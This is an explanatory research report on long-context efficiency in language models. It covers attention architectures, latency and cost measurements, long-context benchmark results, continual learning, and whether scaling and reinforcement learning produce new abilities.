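The simplest change is to use a sliding window in most layers, so that each token attends only to the most recent tokens. *HySparse* (2026) notes that the window can be as small as 128 tokens. Computation in these layers grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and each layer's cache stops growing once the window is full. MiMo-V2-Flash, an open model from Xiaomi, has five sliding-window layers for every layer with full attention. The same mix would cut Llama 3 70B's cache at 128,000 tokens to about 7 GB. But information from far back can then reach a token only through the few full-attention layers or by passing through many windows in turn, so the model has fewer chances to connect distant passages.

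In sparse attention, each token attends to only a selection of the earlier tokens, which can include distant ones. In the version used by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, a lightweight scoring step called the indexer ranks the earlier positions, and the attention step uses only the highest-scoring ones. In about half of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's layers, the indexer selects 512 entries, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). The indexer still scans candidates across the whole context for every new token, so part of the compute needed to read a prompt grows with the square of its length, though that part is much smaller than in full attention.

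If the indexer misses a relevant passage, the layer can't use it. The method works because a few tokens usually get most of the attention. But *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) cites a large evaluation that found this depends strongly on the task and model size. Sparse attention is probably better suited to finding one clause in a contract than to answering a question that depends on every page.

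A linear attention layer keeps a fixed-size block of numbers, which it updates after each token, instead of a growing cache. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one version, Kimi Delta Attention, in which the layer looks up what the block holds for the new token's key, compares it with the new value and writes in the difference, while older information gradually fades. Because the block stays the same size, the millionth token takes the same amount of computation as the thousandth.

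But a fixed-size block can't preserve every detail of a million tokens. *KVBuffer* (2026) notes that basic linear attention is worse at retrieving information from long contexts, which is why developers combine it with some full attention. The open models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 have three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, and Ring-2.5-1T has seven for every one.

A three-to-one mix removes 75% of the growing cache and of the quadratic work. The remaining quarter of that work still grows with the square of the length, so a developer can double the context for the same attention work. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, report that a 48-billion-parameter model with this mix outperformed full attention after identical training, while using up to 75% less cache and generating text up to six times as fast at a million tokens. These are the developer's own results,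 and Kimi K3 is nearly 60 times as large as the model tested. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the case for Kimi K3 at a million tokens rests on benchmark scores, without measurements of how its attention behaves at that length.

Other designs store less for each token. DeepSeek-V2 introduced a method that compresses the keys and values of all heads in a layer into one short list of numbers. Its cache takes up 8.8 GB at 128,000 tokens, about a fifth as much as Llama 3 70B's. Epoch AI estimates that, in exchange, the chips do roughly four times as much attention arithmetic for each token they generate. This trade is good when the chips would otherwise be waiting for data from memory.

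Developers can combine these methods. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that compression makes Ring-2.5-1T's cache about 4.5 times smaller and the linear layers make it another 8 times smaller, or about 36 times smaller in total.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that also compresses along the text, by merging the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into one entry. Some layers merge a few tokens at a time and use an indexer to select which entries to attend to. Others merge far more, up to 128 tokens per entry in the Flash version, and attend to all the entries. At a million tokens, the larger V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. Merging can blur details and prevents a token from attending to others in its own unfinished block, so DeepSeek gave each of these layers a sliding window of recent, uncompressed tokens.

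In September 2026, DeepSeek went further with the model it describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Several layers share one cache, which stores each number in four bits. Apart from a small fixed amount for recent tokens, the cache needs 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 GB for a million tokens, where Llama 3 70B would need 328 GB. The arithmetic for each written token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. Because agents read much more than they write, DeepSeek also designed the model to use less compute for reading than for writing. It uses 8 billion of its parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

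DeepSeek reports only marginal losses from the four-bit cache and better overall results than the previous Flash model. However, it also made the new model larger and improved its training data, so the better results don't prove that the compression did no harm.

### Epoch AI's measurements of closed models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't reveal how their leading models handle attention, so in September 2026 Epoch AI tested the models by measuring how long they took to return the first token of an answer. It sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.

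Each prompt contained text from old books and an instruction to reply only with "OK". Epoch AI switched reasoning off, so for long prompts most of the wait should be time spent processing the prompt. A new 16-digit number near the start of each prompt kept the provider from reusing its cache of the text that followed. Epoch AI tested each length 5 to 14 times, in random order, so that changes in traffic would not look like effects of length.

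It then fitted this formula, in which x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens:

seconds = a + bx + cx²

Each extra token adds the same amount of time if c is zero, and more time than the one before if c is positive. The table includes GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI added later. The waits come from the fitted formula, and the ranges come from a slightly different fitting method.

| Model | c (95% range) | Wait at 100,000 tokens | Wait at 850,000 tokens |
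|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 (6.8 to 9.1) | 1.3 s | 11.2 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.4 (9.0 to 13.0) | 1.9 s | 18.0 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.6 (8.6 to 16.2) | 3.6 s | 27.3 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.2 (−1.2 to 1.3) | 1.8 s | 11.5 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 (−6.3 to 9.7) | 3.8 s | 20.2 s |

The OpenAI models' times clearly grow quadratically, while Sonnet 5's are very close to a straight line. Opus 5's times are much noisier. They fit a straight line, but they don't rule out a curve nearly as steep as Sol's.

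A model with a steeper curve can still be fast at the lengths it accepts today. At 850,000 tokens, Terra is about as fast as Sonnet 5, and Sol is faster than Opus 5. On these fits, Sol would become slower than Opus 5 only at about 1.12 million tokens, beyond its 1.05 million limit.

The measurements include network delays and queues, but three ways of allowing for such delays gave similar curves for the GPT-5.6 models. Costs are harder to infer from these times, because a provider might use more chips for longer prompts, so the time could rise linearly while the cost rose faster. The test also doesn't measure how long the models take to write their responses.

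Epoch AI later found that OpenAI had reduced the quadratic part between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, with c falling 59%, from 11.7 to 4.8. At 850,000 tokens the wait fell from 17.4 to 15.1 seconds, but at 50,000 tokens it rose from 1.3 to 2.3 seconds. A change in the model's design, or in how OpenAI runs it, seems more likely than faster chips alone, which would have shortened both waits.

The difference between the curves would matter much more for longer contexts. This table gives the time another 10,000 tokens would add. The last column is an extrapolation to about ten times the longest prompt tested, and Epoch AI assumed a straight line for the Claude models.

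| Model | At 100,000 tokens | At 1 million tokens | At 10 million tokens (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.07 s | 0.22 s | 1.66 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.14 s | 0.32 s | 2.20 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.13 s | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.22 s | 0.22 s | 0.22 s |

Under the same assumptions, Sol would take about 19 minutes to start answering a 10-million-token prompt, and Sonnet 5 a little over two minutes. Epoch AI calls this a stress test rather than a forecast, because its measurements stop at about a million tokens and the models could behave differently beyond that.

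### What an agent pays to reread its history

An agent works in many small steps, such as running a command, reading the output and choosing the next command. The model stores nothing between steps, so every request has to include the whole history. Providers can store the KV cache from the previous step to avoid processing the history again, and they charge less for cached tokens.

In an example from Epoch AI based on Opus 5's prices, an agent step with 100,000 cached tokens, 1,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs about 8 cents, of which 5 cents is for the cached tokens. With 900,000 cached tokens and the same amount of new work, the step costs 48 cents, of which 45 cents is for the cached tokens.

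These charges add up over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 450 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the history, which reaches 900,000 tokens. Rereading the history at every step costs about $101 in total, while a task with half as many steps would cost about $25. The total grows with the square of the number of steps even though the price per token stays the same. This is true whatever kind of attention the model uses.

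The agent can avoid much of this cost by compacting its history, which means replacing it with a summary. If it cut the history to 20,000 tokens each time it reached 270,000, rereading would cost about $30, and making the three summaries would add a little over $2.

Caches also expire, after five minutes in Epoch AI's example. If a slow test or an absent user delays the next step longer than that, the provider may have to process the history again. At $6.25 per million tokens, reprocessing 900,000 tokens would cost $5.63 instead of 45 cents.

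### Why Codex shortens its history and Claude Code keeps it

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, compacts its history by default before the history reaches 272,000 tokens, although the GPT-5.6 models accept 1.05 million. Anthropic's Claude Code lets the latest Claude models use a million tokens by default.

When a request to a GPT-5.6 model has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the price of input and cached input and charges 1.5 times as much for output. Anthropic charges the same price per token however long the request is. If Anthropic applied OpenAI's surcharge to Opus 5, the cached tokens in Epoch AI's example would cost 90 cents instead of 45.

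Sol's latency curve suggests why OpenAI might want to stop at 272,000 tokens. The part of the wait that grows with the square of context length is about 17% of the total at 272,000 tokens and 42% at 850,000, so compaction keeps Codex in the range where that part adds relatively little. OpenAI also says it designed Codex to avoid unnecessary context, and senior staff have advised users against raising the limit. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may be betting that most tasks don't need a million tokens, or that the savings are worth some loss of performance.

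Anthropic has less reason to shorten the history if its costs rise linearly with the history's length. But its customers still pay for every cached token, so a long history is worthwhile only if it contains details that a summary would lose. An agent may need the exact wording of an error message from 300 steps ago. However, models tend to become less accurate on very long inputs.

The better choice also depends on how often an agent can reuse a summary. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Efficiency Frontier*, tested this with GPT-5.4 mini on 5,000 questions that require combining facts from several passages. They divided the tokens needed to make a summary by the number of questions that used it. For a single question, picking out relevant passages with a simple search was usually more efficient. In settings that demanded high accuracy, summaries that were reused enough took less than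 half as many tokens as giving the model the full text. The passages were short, so the result may not apply to an agent with hundreds of thousands of tokens of history.

Epoch AI expects the way costs grow with context length to influence how developers give agents a memory. If costs keep rising linearly beyond a million tokens, keeping much more history in the context could be economical. If they rise with the square of the length, agents will depend more on frequent compaction and on notes stored outside the model.

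## How well models use a long context, and whether it can replace learning

A long context is worth its cost only if the model can use what is in it. A model's effective context, the length up to which it performs about as well as on short inputs, can be far shorter than its context window. Meta's Llama 4 Scout accepts up to 10 million tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) found that Scout's accuracy on questions about a set of documents fell from 68% with 32,000 tokens of text to 50% with 128,000, just over 1% of its window.

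### How researchers test the use of a long context

In the best-known test, Needle in a Haystack, a researcher puts one sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. Recent models get nearly perfect scores. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from the retrieval software company Chroma, explains that these scores are misleading because the question usually repeats the needle's wording. In one example, the question asks for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the needle contains the words "the best writing tip I received from my college classmate", so an ordinary keyword search would find it.

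Harder tests remove this shortcut in different ways:

- NoLiMa uses needles that share no important words with the question. It might ask which character has been to Helsinki when the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know where the museum is.
- MRCR hides several nearly identical requests in a long conversation and asks for the answer to a particular one, such as the fifth of eight.
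- Document tests ask the model to count, add up or compare facts from many documents.
- State-tracking tests describe a long series of changes and ask for the result, which doesn't appear anywhere in the text.

It is hard to tell how much of a drop in these scores comes from length alone. A longer input often contains more documents to compare or more changes to follow, which makes the task harder. The cleanest experiments keep the question the same and add only filler.

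### What happens when only the length changes

Chroma ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 8 input lengths and 11 positions for the needle. With short inputs, the better models could answer even when the needle and the question used quite different words, but accuracy on those questions fell fastest as the input grew. A single distractor, such as a sentence about advice from a college professor, lowered accuracy, and four distractors lowered it further. With distractors present, GPT models tended to give confident wrong answers, while Claude models more often replied that they couldn't find the answer. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, a result Chroma could not explain.

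Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about past chats, giving them either the full chat history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, which averaged about 300. Every model did significantly better with only the relevant parts, although part of the gap for Claude models came from declining to answer when unsure. Chroma benefits commercially from the conclusion that models need help finding the right passages, but it published its code so others can repeat the tests.

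One explanation for such results is that models fail to find the relevant text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this on five models in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the facts and the question in short maths, coding and general-knowledge problems. Separately, they asked models to recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama 3.1 8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Du and colleagues report drops of 13.9% to 85% even when retrieval was perfect.

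Replacing the essays with blank space helped somewhat, but Llama still did 48% worse at adding up three numbers from a list. Du and colleagues then blocked the model from attending to the filler, leaving it the same words as in the short version, only further apart. Llama's coding score still fell from 57.3% to 7.3%. The researchers connect this drop to earlier findings that training biases models towards some positions in the text.

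The largest drops came mostly from two small open models, and length alone evidently does not always reduce accuracy much. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly with 30,000 tokens of blank space, and Gemini solved more maths problems with the blank space than without it. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a similar test on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, whose arithmetic accuracy stayed within four percentage points up to 63,000 tokens.

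Du and colleagues also found a simple remedy. They asked the model to recite the relevant facts, then gave it a new prompt with only those facts and the question. This works only if the model can find the facts. On maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, the remedy raised the score of Mistral 7B, the other small model, from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% the model reached with no filler. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a different test.

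### Questions that need many documents

Roig tested 35 open models on documents generated from a database of invented facts, which allowed a program to grade every answer. Twenty-six of the models could handle both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and their median loss between the two lengths was 10.4 percentage points. For the 11 that Roig also tested at 200,000 tokens, the average loss between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens was 23.9 points.

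| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 91.2% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.3% | 49.9% | 46.1% |

A good result at one context length is a poor guide to results at the next. GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next were only two points apart at 128,000 tokens, but GLM 4.6's score fell sharply beyond that length. GLM 4.6 also invented answers to 72% of the questions about things the documents never mentioned, and at 200,000 tokens every model invented answers to at least 10% of such questions.

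Accuracy fell most on questions that require combining documents. As the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 81.7% on questions about a single document, and from 93.1% to 60.7% on questions that needed several. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a longer input contains more documents and missing one can make a count or total wrong.

All three studies tested models that are old by late 2026 standards. Roig's came out in March 2026 but covered only open models, most of them from 2024 and 2025.

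### How much of the problem has gone

The leading models have become much better at finding things in very long inputs. The table gives their scores on MRCR v2, mostly for the version with eight near-identical requests. The models' developers reported these scores, and the input lengths don't match exactly.

| Model | Shorter input | Near 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% (128,000) | 26.3% |
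| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256,000) | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256,000) | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000 to 512,000) | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256,000 to 512,000) | 96.3% |

The November 2025 figures for Gemini come from R&D World, a trade publication, and the September 2026 figures for the two GPT models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored only 18.5% at a million tokens. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a widely read programming blog, suggests that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the long-standing problems with long contexts, which seems fair for this kind of search.

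Progress was not steady, though. Opus 4.7 was much worse than Opus 4.6 at picking one request out of eight, but better at fixing software (87.6% against 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified). The technology site allthings.how took the two Claude rows from Anthropic's documentation, which also gives the software scores.

Models also do fairly well on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, an independent test of combining facts. Its questions are about sets of real documents, such as company reports and legal papers, containing 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. In mid-November 2026, Kimi K3 led with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. Kimi K3 relies mostly on linear attention, so this design, which needs less compute, can work well at such lengths. But the longest sets fill only a tenth of the context window many models now have. The test also has no short version of the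 same questions, so the errors may have little to do with length.

Newer models still do badly when they have to work something out from the whole input. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. In one task, the model reads a long list of swaps between cups and must work out where the balls end up. Each step is trivial, but one missed swap can ruin the answer. At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and other leading models had nearly perfect recall. But they often did no better than simple baselines, such as guessing, on the cup task and two similar tasks involving piles of coins and market orders.

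Yen and colleagues told the models not to write code and limited how long they could reason, and some reasoning models ran out of tokens before making much progress. An agent that can write a short program would solve the cup task easily, so the scores probably understate what agents can do with orderly data. Code helps less with tracking the state of a negotiation or a half-finished research project. Yen and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, and its near-perfect recall is weak evidence of how it would do.

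Other recent tests had similar results. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 often did well on the simplest questions about inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply as the questions became harder. In *General Decision Models* (2026), two current open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, lost accuracy even as inputs grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and they made least use of evidence in the middle of the text.

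Training a model for a longer window can also make it worse at other tasks. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compares long- and short-context versions of two families of open models, Phi-3 and OLMo 3. The long-context versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. Larger developers may be able to avoid this with more training.

### Why reading is different from learning

Even a model that used its whole context perfectly would not be learning in Patel's sense, because its parameters would not change and its history would be lost or summarised once the window filled.

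Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and handing the next one written instructions. No instructions would be good enough, because much of the skill comes from practice. He grants that models pick up a user's preferences during a session, but they lose them when it ends. In one example, Claude Code undid an improvement he and the model had worked out together, because the reason for it was missing from the summary.

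Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He called the lack of continual learning one of the reasons AGI is still about a decade away. He compared the context to working memory and the parameters to a hazy recollection of the training text. People build up a kind of context during the day and turn some of it into lasting memory while they sleep, and Karpathy said language models have no equivalent step.

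A calculation from that conversation shows how different the two kinds of memory are. Llama 3 70B has about 1.1 trillion bits of parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or about 0.07 bits per token. Its KV cache uses about 2.6 million bits per token, about 35 million times as much. The cache is highly redundant, so this compares storage rather than knowledge. But it helps explain why models can quote from their context but remember most of their training text only vaguely. It also shows how much a model would have to compress its experience to store it in its parameters.

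Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raised a more fundamental objection on the same podcast in September 2025. He argued that language models learn to imitate what people would say, without a goal in the world that could show whether they were right. He also thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, so it has to learn about its job and the people it works with as it goes. RL training addresses part of this because it rewards results, but it ends before the model is released to users.

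### Whether learning in context could be enough

A model may be able to do much office work without updating its parameters. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. An employee who had read that much about a company, and could look up the rest, would be useful in many jobs. Notes also have an advantage over human experience, because every copy of a model can use them immediately. These points support the forum reply to Patel on continual learning.

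The argument is stronger for facts and instructions than for skills and judgement, which a model would have to infer from examples. Yen and colleagues also tested this kind of inference by having models predict the moves of rock-paper-scissors players with particular habits, rank papers as a particular reviewer would, and guess a chess player's next move from that player's earlier games.

More examples should make these tasks easier. Performance sometimes improved at moderate lengths but declined at long ones, and many leading models barely beat the simple baselines, especially at forecasting. Forecasts of market prices are weak evidence, since hardly anyone predicts those well, but the rock-paper-scissors players followed strategies that a model could have learned. Models therefore seem much better at looking up a stated preference than at inferring an unstated one from hundreds of examples.

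### Summaries and notes

In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) argue that agents don't need most of their history. They compared agents that kept their full history with agents that summarised it often, typically limiting the context to between 16,000 and 50,000 tokens. The tasks included repairing real software, working at a command line, serving simulated customers and researching questions on Wikipedia. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy with short contexts. On software tasks, performance held up reasonably well even when the agent summarised after every action.

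Most of these tasks consist of one repair or one request, so a summary has little to preserve. The results are less informative about work that builds on weeks of experience, which is the kind of work Patel has in mind.

Summaries can also lose exact wording. In one phase of the experiments in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026), 27 of 40 code changes could be applied when the agent had the full context, but only 15 of 40 when it had a compressed one. A change usually has to match the existing code exactly, which may explain the drop. The main experiment found no overall loss in completed tasks, but agents with the full context succeeded 96% to 98% of the time, so a small loss would have been hard to detect.

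As well as summaries, an agent can keep notes and files outside its context. *EdgeBench* (2026) describes a test of how far these can replace a larger window. Two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 42 tasks for up to 12 hours. Both had the same access to files and notes, but one had a context window of 200,000 tokens and the other had one million. The version with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Notes and files therefore did not fully make up for the smaller window, although the gap is modest for a fivefold difference in size.

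This fits Belcak and colleagues' results if longer tasks produce more details that matter later. OpenAI acknowledges that repeated summaries can leave out why an earlier fix failed, which is similar to Patel's complaint. In September 2026 it introduced an experimental feature for GPT-6 Astra in Codex that keeps notes from one context window to the next and lets the model search earlier windows. OpenAI has not said how much the feature improves results. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup that preserved its reasoning and compacted its history, compared with 62.7% in the standard setup.

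### Letting the model query its own context

A long document doesn't have to go into the context. Belcak and colleagues stored long inputs as files and let the model read selected parts with ordinary computer commands. Their tests included AA-LCR and versions of the needle test with up to a million tokens. Here too, the models lost little or no accuracy compared with using long contexts.

*Recursive Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab, describes a method in which the model writes code to split up a long text, sends the pieces to new copies of itself, and combines their answers. On questions that required comparing many pairs of entries in a dataset, GPT-5 scored less than 0.1% when it read the data directly and 58% with this method.

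That is a large gain on the kind of task that makes long contexts difficult. But the method depends on the model searching for the right things and dividing the work well. The model may never read two passages together if they seem unrelated, even when the connection between them is the important one. The method also doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model is no better at the next task unless it saves what it found.

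### Changing the parameters during use

A model that trains on its own experience would be the direct answer to Patel, Karpathy and Sutton. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a 2025 paper from MIT, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model read a passage, wrote notes on what followed from it, and trained on those notes. RL training had taught it to write notes that led to better answers later. The model then answered 47.0% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 32.7% before training on the notes and 33.5% after training on the passage alone.

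Training on new text alone taught the model almost nothing it could use, and even with the better method, it answered wrong more than half the time. A model that still had the passage in its context could have looked up the answers. The trained model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones, which doesn't happen with notes kept in a file.

Another approach updates some of the model's parameters as it reads, so that they store some of what the KV cache would otherwise hold. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model of this kind predicted text about as well as one with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at finding a specific detail planted in a long text, because it had lost most of the details in compression. For now, updating parameters is better suited to absorbing the general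 content of a text than to remembering particular facts, and an agent would still need notes or a long context for those.

Personal parameters would also make models more expensive to run, because one read of the parameters could no longer serve hundreds of users. Providers could avoid most of the extra cost by storing each user's changes as a small add-on to a shared model. They would still have to check that a model that keeps changing remains safe and reliable, whereas a user can read a file of notes and delete a mistake.

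## Whether more compute brings new abilities or more of the same

The returns argument claims that more training compute only makes models better at what they already do. Testing this means deciding what counts as a new ability, and people use "new" for different things:

- A task becomes possible. A model solves a kind of problem that no earlier model could solve in any number of attempts.
- A model uses a method that its training data did not contain.
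- A model becomes reliable enough for a new use. If it gets one invoice in ten wrong, someone has to check every invoice, but if it gets one in 100,000 wrong, perhaps nobody does.

A model can solve a previously impossible problem with a textbook method, and an original method may work only once in 50 attempts, so evidence for one kind of newness is weak evidence for the others.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

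In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called these abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Models began to do three-digit addition at roughly 10²² to 10²³ FLOP of training compute. GPT-3 and Chinchilla never beat chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and Google's PaLM beat it only at its largest size, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

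Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method creates many of these jumps. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in BIG-bench appeared under just two measures, one of which gives credit only when the whole answer is exactly right. If a model has to write a five-digit sum and its errors on each digit are independent, raising its accuracy per digit from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the share of completely correct sums from 3% to 33% to 77%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for its arithmetic, its scores rose gradually with model size.

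Some jumps remain even with gradual scoring. Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on certain tasks stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, whichever measure they used. The scoring objection also matters less to users than to forecasters. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so someone who needs correct sums sees a real jump, even if a better measure would have predicted it.

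### How small gains add up over long tasks

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a long task. If any mistake ruins the task and mistakes are independent, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of steps. A model with 99% accuracy per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that to 90%.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
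|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the length of task it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, and its success rate on a 1,000-step task rises from about one in 23,000 to more than one in three. The same improvement looks negligible on a test of single steps. More reliable steps make the long task possible in practice, without any new method. The small reductions in loss that the scaling laws predict could therefore matter a lot for long tasks.

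In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues tested whether larger models can carry out longer tasks. To remove the need for knowledge or planning, they gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the models had to look up some of the words and add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even where smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. A short test would therefore have shown hardly any benefit from the extra size.

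Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, so assuming a constant error rate is too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues edited the history to include different numbers of wrong totals, and found that models made more mistakes after seeing mistakes of their own. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not. GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, while the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 432.

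Larger models could do longer tasks, but a change in training fixed a problem that size did not. Most real work differs from the experiment mainly because people and agents can notice and correct their mistakes. An agent that runs tests on its code can finish long tasks despite a fairly high error rate, as long as the tests catch the errors.

### Whether RL training adds abilities

Reasoning models owe much of their success to RL, but researchers disagree about whether RL teaches them new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues gave a base model and its RL-trained version each problem many times, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

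The RL versions solved more problems in maths, coding and visual reasoning than the base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given dozens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more likely to produce good solutions that the base model could already produce. RL also seemed to narrow the range of problems a model could solve given enough attempts, whereas training on a stronger model's outputs could widen it.

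For example, a base model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). If RL raises the success rate to 60%, pass@256 hardly changes. The model has become much more reliable, but it can't do anything it couldn't do before.

Allowing many attempts also rewards guessing. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who picks at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand and found valid reasoning. Later in 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied with a stricter measure that requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. By that measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems at every number of attempts. Wen's team used another language model to check the reasoning, and it may have missed errors.

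Another reply is that the early experiments used too little RL. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some types of puzzle that the starting model had failed at in every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks the starting model did worst. More RL added little on tasks it already did well, which fits what Yue and colleagues found.

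Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested for abilities that are new in the second sense, meaning methods absent from training. They taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used RL to train it to apply two of them in a row. The model could then combine more than two, which it had never practised. Training on worked examples of the same problems did not have this effect. This is good evidence that RL can teach a general way of combining skills, though inventing the skills would be a bigger step.

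Pass@k is also impractical for long tasks. If a base model has a 10% chance of getting each of ten steps right, it completes the whole task once in ten billion attempts. If RL raises the chance per step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. The base model arguably had the ability already, but nobody could have observed it, so for agents there is often no practical difference between better reliability and a new ability.

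These studies used small open models. Leading developers use far more RL on a much wider range of tasks, so the replies probably describe their models better. Outsiders can't run the test on those models because the companies don't release the base versions.

### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. GPT-4o, a model without trained reasoning, scored 5% on them in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute per puzzle. Changing the model raised the score by about 70 points, and the extra inference compute added 12. The gain from changing the model reflects a new training method, longer reasoning, and OpenAI's use of three quarters of the public training puzzles to train o3.

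ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, was designed to resist this approach. At first, o3 scored about 3%. By December, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54%, and in February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77%.

Some of that progress came from better software around the models. A small company, Poetiq, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by having the model repeatedly propose, test and revise solutions. Targeted training probably helped too. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, noticed that Gemini 3 matched a puzzle's numbers to the correct colours, which the prompt did not mention. This suggests that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, though not that it had seen the hidden puzzles. The winning team in the 2025 competition used a model of only 4 billion parameters, at about 20 cents per puzzle. With the right training data, it reached 24%, much better than o3 had done a few months earlier.

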